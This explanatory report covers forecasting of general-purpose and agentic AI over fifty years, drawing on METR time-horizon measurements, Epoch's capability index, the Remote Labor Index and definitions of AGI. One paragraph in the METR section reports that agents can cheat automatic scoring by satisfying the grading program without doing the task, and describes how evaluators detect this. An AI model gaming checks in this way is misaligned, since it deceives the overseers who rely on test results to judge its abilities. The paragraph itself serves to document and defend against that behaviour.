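# Forecasting major advances in general-purpose and agentic AI over the next fifty years

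## The question and the terms it needs

Forecasting general-purpose AI means estimating what future AI systems will be able to do, and when. A general-purpose system handles many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and operating a computer, whereas older software handled one. Forecasters study test scores over time, trends in the computing power and data that go into the systems, and researchers' expectations. Some combine these in mathematical models. The field is young, and when Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed it for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, they found too few forecasts with known outcomes to calibrate the methods.

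The question is how many more advances as large as those of the past decade to expect between 2026 and 2076, and how soon. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), by early 2026 leading systems could pass licensing exams in law and medicine, write working software from a simple request, and answer PhD-level science questions as well as specialists. No system did any of this reliably when ChatGPT launched in late 2022.

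An advance of this size is a *capability leap*, meaning that it lets AI systems do a broad class of work they could not do before. Raising an exam score from 80% to 85% between one model and the next is a routine gain, whereas going from suggesting a line or two of code to turning a bug report into a working repair is a leap. A leap can build up from many routine gains or start from something that looks minor. Bengio and colleagues recount that language models were poor at adding large numbers until researchers prompted them to work step by step, and then performance jumped. Addition is a narrow task, but developers later trained models to work through problems in steps as a matter of course, which opened up a broad class of work, especially in mathematics and programming.

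The number of leaps depends on where one ends and the next begins. AI agents that carry out long jobs on a computer rely on the same step-by-step reasoning that made models good at mathematics, and a reasonable person could count the two advances as one leap or two. A forecast of "five more leaps by 2050" is therefore hard to interpret until the forecaster lists what would qualify.

### Three traits

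A *general* system can switch between unrelated jobs without being rebuilt. For example, the same assistant can draft a letter to a landlord and then repair a spreadsheet formula. A *context-aware* system uses the surrounding facts to work out what a request means. If told to book "the usual place" for Thursday, it finds the restaurant in old messages and notices that Thursday is a public holiday. An *agentic* system pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and correcting mistakes, without instructions for each step. If asked to organise a house move, it would collect quotes, book a van, discover that the lift is out of service that day, and rebook.

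Generality and agency can occur separately. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a flat, steers around a chair and returns to its charger is slightly agentic but has no generality, while a chatbot without tools is roughly the reverse. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that a much stronger system could excel at many kinds of cognitive work, enough to meet an economic definition of general intelligence, and still be unable to pursue goals on its own.

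### How developers make and use a model

Most current systems start as a neural network, a large web of simple numerical units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In *pretraining*, developers feed the network huge amounts of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. With text, the network predicts the next fragment, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts the connections to reduce the error. After trillions of examples, the network has broad knowledge. *Pretraining loss* is the remaining error on text the model has not seen, so lower is better. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not dependably do what a user asks.

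Further training makes the base model useful. Developers may show it worked examples, and they increasingly rely on *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries tasks and the training process rewards success. The reward can come from people who compare answers and choose the one they prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or the answer to an equation is right. Developers can run automatic checks cheaply and in enormous numbers, which is a large part of why models have improved so much at mathematics and code. There is no similarly convenient way to judge whether a research plan is good.

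A trained model needs computation each time someone uses it. This is called *inference compute*, and using more of it can produce a better answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it drowns. A model that answered at once chose a sugar cube and justified the choice line by line. A *reasoning* model first wrote out intermediate steps, considered a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, and chose coffee because the other two fitted badly. Part of this ability comes from extra training, but a developer can also let the same model work longer on a hard problem without making it larger.

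A model on its own produces text or other output. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in ordinary software, usually called *scaffolding*, that gives it a goal and tools such as a web browser, a file store for notes and a place to run code. The model writes out an action, the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose its next action. This loop repeats until the job is finished or something stops it. An agent's ability therefore depends on both the model and the scaffolding, and better scaffolding can raise performance without new training.

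In December 2026, AI is better at work that a computer can check than at work it cannot. The latest five-yearly report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence lists mathematics and software development among the fields that AI is already transforming, according to Smith (2026), *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. It also describes a shift of effort towards reasoning and inference compute as data and computing power become constraints. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from the evaluation organisation METR, adds in its full title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The exponential trend continues on checkable tasks. But when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's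 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that agents manage far shorter tasks in real research work than benchmark trends imply.

### Compute, efficiency and their product

Training compute and algorithmic efficiency account for much of the growth behind these systems. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as one multiplication or one addition). *Algorithmic efficiency* is how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year.

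Suppose a developer trains this year's model with 4 times the compute of last year's, using methods that are 3 times as efficient. Effective compute has grown by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12, so matching the new model with last year's methods would take 12 times last year's compute. If both rates held for a second year, effective compute would grow by a factor of 12 × 12 = 144 over the two years.

The same figures can be expressed as a *doubling time*, the time a quantity takes to double. Growth of 4 times a year means doubling every six months, and growth of 12 times a year means doubling about every three and a third months. If the supply of chips stopped growing while methods kept improving at 3 times a year, effective compute would still double about every seven and a half months. Forecasters treat the two factors separately because one can reach a limit while the other keeps growing.

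*Algorithmic progress in language models* records that Hernandez and Brown used the idea of effective compute in 2020 to track efficiency in computer vision. The measure simplifies what happens in practice. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, explains that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so the "3 times" in the example might be 2 at one scale and 10 at another. In that case, part of the gain credited to new ideas comes from growth in compute, which is then counted twice. Much of the measured gain may also come from better training data, which makes "algorithmic" a loose label. Effective compute also covers only training, so it leaves out the improvement a model gets from working longer on each question. That omission matters more now than it did in 2022.

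### What counts as AGI

Many forecasts concern a single milestone, artificial general intelligence or AGI: roughly, AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. The "roughly" does a great deal of damage. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They called this high-level machine intelligence. A more recent panel of experts and experienced forecasters worked from the definition in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Side by side, the two look like this:

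| | High-level machine intelligence (researcher survey) | AGI (expert panel) |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task, with no exemption for physical work | Non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than a 90th-percentile professional of 2025, on at least 90% of the tasks |
| Cost | Lower than human labour | Up to five times that of human labour |
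| Availability | Feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it | Commercially available |

A system that did all office work superbly, but cost twice as much as a person and could not wire a house, would meet the panel's definition once a company sold it. It would fail the survey's definition on both cost and wiring, and could keep failing for decades if robotics proves slow. The survey's definition is easier to meet on availability, since a system that never left the laboratory would count. Two forecasters with identical beliefs about the technology could therefore give dates far apart if one answered the panel's question and the other the survey's. The panel's question also requires a guess about other people's judgement, because the event to predict was a majority of panellists agreeing that AGI exists.

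Even small changes in a question's wording affect forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked a smaller set of their respondents about the automation of every *occupation* instead of every *task*. The two are nearly the same thing, but the combined forecast for occupations was more than sixty years later, a gap longer than the period to 2076. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. These respondents had first thought through particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have affected their answers. Some may also have pictured actual adoption, even though the question told them to consider only feasibility.

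*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by human-level cognitive ability, regardless of its economic value. It uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that could take over the economy's work, including physical tasks.

A definition also has to specify which moment it refers to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. These moments can be far apart. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption, though software spreads much faster than electric motors did. A capability leap happens at the first of these moments, so it can occur in 2040 and barely affect employment until 2055.

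### Four shapes for fifty years

AI could follow any of four broad trajectories over the next fifty years. In a *steady stream of breakthroughs*, AI gains new capabilities in distinct jumps that arrive at a roughly constant rate, perhaps one every few years. Under *continued exponential trends*, computing power, efficiency and measured ability each keep multiplying by roughly the same factor every year, much as computing power on chips doubled about every two years for five decades. In a *slowdown*, progress continues but slows because chips, energy, data, money or good ideas run short. Antibiotic discovery slowed similarly after its rapid progress from the 1940s to the 1960s. In *acceleration through research automation*, AI systems do a growing share of AI research and development, so each generation helps produce the next one sooner.

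The comparisons with chips and antibiotics come from Bengio and colleagues, who also present four OECD scenarios for the years to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They regard all four as plausible. Three closely match trajectories above, and the fourth, a stall, is an extreme slowdown. None is a steady stream of breakthroughs, perhaps because four years is too short to distinguish a constant rate of rare events from a run of good or bad luck. Over fifty years, the trajectories can also follow one another. Exponential growth might hold into the 2030s, slow when power stations or chip factories cannot keep up with demand, and resume after a leap that nobody has yet thought of.

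## Agentic ability, measured by the length of task completed

Most tests of AI are useful for only a few years, because a test hard enough for the systems of 2026 would have given every 2019 system a zero, and a test that suited 2019 would now give every system full marks. In March 2025, METR proposed a scale that covers both periods, based on how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the time skilled people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes on half its attempts. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

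The horizon measures how difficult a task is, although its name obscures this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page updated with new estimates, reports that agents typically finish several times faster than people on the tasks they get right. Many short tasks also do not add up to a long one. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system cannot be divided this way, because each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

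An agent that cannot notice and correct its mistakes tends to fail at long tasks, so task length is a reasonable stand-in for agency. Kwa and colleagues read through samples of failed runs. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of 31 runs. o1, a reasoning model from 2024, did so in only 2 of 32, even though the tasks it failed were harder. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4.

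### Timing the humans

The original set contained 170 automatically scored tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 take from a minute to 30 hours. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and working out from examples how to convert data between two formats takes 56 minutes. The last seven are machine-learning research problems with a fixed length of eight hours.

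METR contracted professionals with an average of about five years' experience and timed their attempts at the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. For example, times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half.

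When METR has no usable human times for a task, someone with relevant expertise estimates its length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed a later set of 228 tasks and found that 29% of the human times were expert estimates. Estimates are most common among the long tasks, which matter most for new models. *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 release in which METR introduced this set, includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

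In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) calculated that 80% of these task-length estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Errors of that size tend to inflate the best models' horizons, because many of the tasks that look longest have overestimated lengths. One correction would cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any cut from zero to 60%.

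Errors in the human task times affect the estimated growth rate less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task is really half as long as METR supposes, every horizon halves but the doubling time stays the same. A bias that grows with task length would distort the growth rate more. METR may have introduced such a bias by using stronger professionals on the harder tasks, but this remains untested.

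METR's task lengths are based on the times of contractors who lacked prior context for each task, as a new employee would. When METR tested some fixes to its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR therefore advises reading a "two-hour task" as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. If the same ratio held more widely, a 40-hour task on METR's scale would take an experienced insider about two to eight hours.

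### Running the agents and fitting the curve

Each model, inside a scaffold, attempts the same tasks from the same instructions, typically eight times per task. Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. When t equals h, the success rate is one half. The curve depends on the ratio of the two times, which is why it appears as an S when METR plots task length on a logarithmic scale. Turning the formula round gives the horizon at any success rate p:

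horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86, its 80% horizon is about a fifth of two hours, or 24 minutes. The same model would complete about 20% of ten-hour tasks.

That gap between 50% and 80% is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, with almost the same doubling time. A 50% success rate also averages over tasks with very different success rates. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Someone deciding whether to delegate a job would want to know which of these groups it falls into, but can't work that out from the horizon.

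People also fail at the longer tasks, succeeding in only 286 of 558 timed attempts. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore argues that a fixed success rate is too strict as tasks lengthen, and that a comparison with human reliability puts human-level horizons at roughly 2026 to 2027. METR gives its human success rates little weight because the contractors had poor incentives to finish long tasks. Both points have some merit, and settling the question would require paying people properly to finish very long tasks.

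Careless errors on easy tasks can raise a model's 50% horizon. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest measured horizon, about 12 hours. When METR replaced the model's real results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect ones, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over two hours. The errors had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it crossed 80% at a shorter task length and 50% at a longer one.

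A handful of tasks can also change the result. When METR left out the tasks that anyone can read online, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to a little over seven, almost entirely because of a few research problems on which it had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR suspects the drop is due to the small number of tasks, which is probably right, but that would still make the 12-hour figure unreliable.

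Nguyen and Fithian questioned a more basic assumption, that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Their more flexible curve predicted unseen results better and was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size. A doubling of the horizon is well defined on METR's task set, but it does not mean that ability has doubled.

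When tasks are scored automatically, an agent can cheat by satisfying the scoring program without doing the work. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, then several people review them and correct the scores. For the 2026 task set, it also rewrote or removed tasks that were easy to exploit. These checks catch only the cheating that reviewers recognise, so they have to improve as agents do.

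Rising cost is harder to rule out as an explanation for the trend. Reasoning models use more inference compute, and METR checks that its limit on each run leaves a model enough room to work. Its results therefore show what a model can do with an ample budget, but not how much of the improvement comes from better models rather than higher spending. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, also discusses this issue. If spending per run explains much of the trend, growth should slow once customers refuse to pay more.

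### The trend has steepened

Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date and found that horizons doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, from 2019 to 2025. Later measurements give a faster growth rate for recent years, partly because models improved faster and partly because METR changed the tasks.

| Task set | Period | Doubling time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
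| Original, 170 tasks | 2019–2025 | 207 days | 166–240 days |
| Original, with later models added | Since 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days | – |

The difference between 165 and 131 days comes mainly from the new tasks. They lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR believes the new set is better but draws on a slightly different range of difficulty. Since changing a third of the tasks shifted the trend this much, its margin of error should be wider than its confidence interval suggests.

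The uncertainty intervals for individual models get much wider as the models become more capable. Cotra (2026) gives the range for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and explains that the model had solved nearly all the tasks in the set.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
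| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

Every row except the last predates a March 2026 correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May, METR added a warning that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

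The update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026 adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. At the original seven-month rate, o3's two-hour horizon would have grown to only about 14 hours by then.

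If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown about twentyfold in the 19 months since o3, doubling every four and a half months or less. All of that growth happened above 30 minutes, so the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found cannot explain it. The acceleration therefore looks real, although "about a working week" is imprecise and the human times for the longest tasks are again estimates.

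### Beyond software that a program can check

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that people widely share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work. METR rejects that reading. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested the objection that the chart's tasks are mostly software, and found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software. For operating a computer by looking at the screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images.

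A hundredfold gap amounts to between five and seven doublings. If AI improved at visual tasks as fast as at software tasks, its visual ability would trail by three to four years at a doubling time of seven months, and by about two years at the recent rate. Whether AI is improving at the same pace in fields that nobody has measured is a much more important uncertainty than today's gap.

Real work is also messier than a test. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as an environment that changes while the agent works. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the less messy ones. This is good evidence against an early plateau, though even the messy tasks were scored automatically. METR later found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running a scoring program.

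The November update includes tasks that call for this kind of judgement. In one, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new AI evaluations, and accounts of the results conflict. Newsroom America reports that none of the designs was useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. According to Faisal's article, no model cleared the bar. Newsroom America's two statements are compatible if a design can clear the bar without being useful, perhaps by being a competent proposal that METR would still not adopt.

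Even on the less favourable reading, the models went from clear failure to roughly borderline in a year. That is progress, but nobody can fit a doubling time to it. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Such tasks need expert graders, who are slow and disagree with one another, and a "borderline" grade can't be converted into hours. The gap in OpenAI's internal data between assigned work and benchmark tasks supports this view, though people disagree about what the gap means.

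METR's recent assessments of new models rely less on the time horizon. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and called it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this judgment mainly on one demanding exercise in speeding up the training of a small language model, together with a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at Anthropic. For its wider view of the company, METR points to internal evidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of that evidence.

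### Extending the line

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a one-month task, or 167 working hours, and their central estimate was mid-2029. A horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 that doubled every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours in mid-2027.

A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long as 16 hours, the limit of what METR could measure in May 2026. Reaching it from there would take about seven doublings (2^7 = 128). At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take until June 2028 (25 months), and at seven months, until June 2030 (49 months). Starting instead from the working week reported in November 2026 gives dates within a few months of these.

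Those dates are for 50% success on tidy software tasks, with task length measured by how long a newcomer would take. A stricter but reasonable standard is 80% success on tasks that would take an experienced insider a year. Requiring 80% success divides the horizon by about 5, and measuring by an insider's time divides it by another 5 to 18, so together they add between 4.6 and 6.5 doublings. This moves the date to between late 2029 and mid-2030 at the fast rate, or to 2033 or 2034 at the slow rate. Very strict standards thus postpone the milestone by less than four years if the exponential trend holds, but METR's data can't guarantee that it will.

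Measurement would become impractical first. One person's attempt at a year-long task would take nearly four-fifths as many hours as all the human attempts behind the original paper combined. METR would need dozens of such tasks, with several people attempting each. By the time the first contractor finished, the length of task that the newest models could complete would have doubled three times at the recent rate, so the models under test would be out of date.

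Extrapolating the trend over fifty years gives a meaningless result. Six hundred months at seven months per doubling is about 86 doublings, which would take the horizon from 16 hours to around 6 × 10^23 working years in 2076. A task that long would occupy everyone now alive for some 75 trillion years. The horizon would exceed a forty-year career, or 80,000 hours, much sooner, in 2033 at the slow rate and in early 2030 at the fast one. Beyond that point, no individual could finish a task to provide the human comparison. Most large projects also involve many people working in parallel, which METR's definition of a task deliberately excludes.

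Kwa and colleagues also point out that an AGI could technically have an infinite time horizon. If a system can do whatever a skilled person can, given any amount of time, there is no task length at which it starts to fail. The measured horizon would then shoot up at some finite date, which the smooth exponential trend would not predict. Time horizons can inform forecasts for the late 2020s and perhaps the early 2030s. The capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks, avoids this problem, but its scores do not translate into hours of work.

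## General ability, measured across many kinds of task

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on about 50 benchmarks into one number for each of about 200 models. Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks with a fixed method of marking. The index covers many fields besides software and doesn't require data on how long tasks take people.

Models from different years, such as GPT-3.5 and a model from 2026, are hard to compare because they have rarely taken the same tests. Developers stop reporting a benchmark once every new model gets nearly full marks. Exam boards compare pupils who sat different exams by using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of the exams and the ability of the pupils together. Epoch applies the same method to AI benchmarks and models.

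### One scale from many benchmarks

In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

As with METR's curve, a model should score 50% when its ability equals the difficulty, and the slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. METR bases difficulty on how long tasks take people, whereas Epoch infers it from models' scores.

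Two benchmarks in the index have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Suppose two models take both:

| | WeirdML score | ARC-AGI score | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 39% | 25% | 140 |
| Model B | 59% | 72% | 150 |

The last column shows the ability implied by each score s, D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α, which comes from rearranging the formula. Model A's implied ability is 139.8 on WeirdML and 140.2 on ARC-AGI, and Model B's is about 150 on both. The gains of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI therefore both represent about ten points of ability.

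In real results, different benchmarks can imply different abilities for the same model. For example, a score of 59% on WeirdML would imply an ability of 150, while 48% on ARC-AGI would imply 145. If both benchmarks were equally noisy, the best fit would be about 145.6, much closer to the ARC-AGI estimate, because ARC-AGI has a steeper curve, so the same error in score changes the ability estimate less.

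Because nobody knows the difficulties in advance, the fitting software estimates every ability, difficulty and slope at once. Models tested on several benchmarks link the old tests to the new ones. The zero point is arbitrary, since adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. The size of a point is also arbitrary. Epoch fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify.

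The scale is less reliable at both ends. Scores for early, weak models are very uncertain, with Epoch AI putting LLaMA-7B, from February 2023, anywhere between 66 and 101. At the top, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, warns that the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Nearly every model scores close to zero on them at first, which makes it hard to distinguish a very hard benchmark from an extremely hard one.

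A single number can summarise a model's general ability only because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test for this reason, but says the index can overrate a model whose developer trained it to do well on particular benchmarks.

### Faster growth since 2024

Epoch AI published these scores, among many others, from data up to December 2025:

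| Model | Released | ECI | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104–122 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 115–133 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 140–144 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 152–158 |

The index rose about 4 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 20 points in the next 14 months. That comparison exaggerates the acceleration, because GPT-4 was far ahead of its contemporaries and its score is very uncertain. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the best score at each date and found that growth sped up by 90% in April 2024. METR's time horizons showed a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

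Epoch AI then ran a stricter test in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a later version of the coding benchmark. Researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to only the early data for each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They checked each curve's predictions over the following months, then added another data point and repeated the process.

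Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines described these measures best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best.

Epoch AI attributes the speed-up to reasoning models but can't tell which change caused it, because developers adopted written-out reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more inference compute within the same few months. WeirdML V2 allows only five code submissions and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions, which may be why progress on WeirdML V2 continued at its earlier rate. Progress there may also have sped up without being detected, since the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning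 models, too little to show a change in the trend reliably.

If the explanation about training is right, progress sped up in the areas developers trained for, which is narrower than a speed-up in general ability. The three measures that show acceleration all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Two of them, the mathematics index and the ECI, also share some benchmarks.

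For a long forecast, the shape of the curve matters more than the 90% figure. A pair of straight lines implies that progress sped up once, in 2024, while an exponential or hyperbolic curve implies that it keeps speeding up. Results up to early 2026 don't settle which is right, because on any single measure several of the faster-than-linear curves did about as well as the pair of lines.

### Paid work and open problems

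Freelance work is a good test of whether the gain extends beyond mathematics and code. The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 real projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, or an average of about 25 hours and nearly $600 per project. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product.

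People then compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Scale Labs uses a majority vote of three evaluators and reports 94.4% agreement. That figure meant little while nearly every project failed, because evaluators who rejected everything would have agreed even more often.

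When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent's automation rate was 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) put Fable 5.2 at 41.3% and two slightly older models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, at about 21% each.

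Better scaffolding accounts for some of the early rise. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5's budget was $150 per project. If every attempt had used the full budget, each acceptable project would have cost about $950 in AI fees, more than the average human price. At a 41.3% success rate, the same budget would reduce that to about $360, excluding the cost of checking which projects had failed.

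Checking the projects is expensive because software can't yet do it reliably. For a brief that asked for a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator and a malformed 3D model. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety had calibrated on older models estimated GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, but human evaluators put it at 6.25%. The index is valuable evidence on generality because the best score has risen about sixteenfold in 13 months, even though most of the projects have no answer that a program could mark.

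Memorisation is another possible explanation for high benchmark scores, because questions and answers can leak into training data. It cannot explain how AI solved open problems in mathematics and physics in 2026, since no answers existed to memorise. In pre-release testing, Anthropic's new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. They also took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer can verify every step. The proof dates from the 1990s, so formalising it demonstrates the ability to sustain long work more than originality.

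Solved problems show that a model can produce new knowledge, but not how often it would do so on a problem picked at random. Developers announce the problems that their models solve and have less reason to list the ones that their models fail to solve.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models ordinary office work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. The best performers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In an earlier, smaller trial, AI had failed every task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, and none met the standard for an employee. A score of 65% also overstates how useful the work is, because a report with accurate figures and the wrong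 conclusion might earn most of the marks and still need rewriting.

The gaps follow no simple pattern. In July, AI systems still could not do the Remote Labor Index tasks of transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game, though both are quick for a skilled person. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He finds that it still does much worse than people at important parts of many tasks, and that its failures have become harder to describe now that simple errors are rarer.

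Mollick's definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work by design, and METR's software tasks and Epoch's office tasks involve none. Anthropic reports substantial progress on robotics evaluations, but the growth rates from the measures above can't be used to forecast when AI will wire houses or nurse patients.

### Whether "exponential" describes AI or the ruler

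Comparing growth rates assumes that a unit means the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, so we can ask whether a kettle is heating faster than before. Epoch AI likewise says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on the ECI should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis's objection to equal units applies here too. Higher scores generally mean better models, but the size of a gap depends on how the scale was built.

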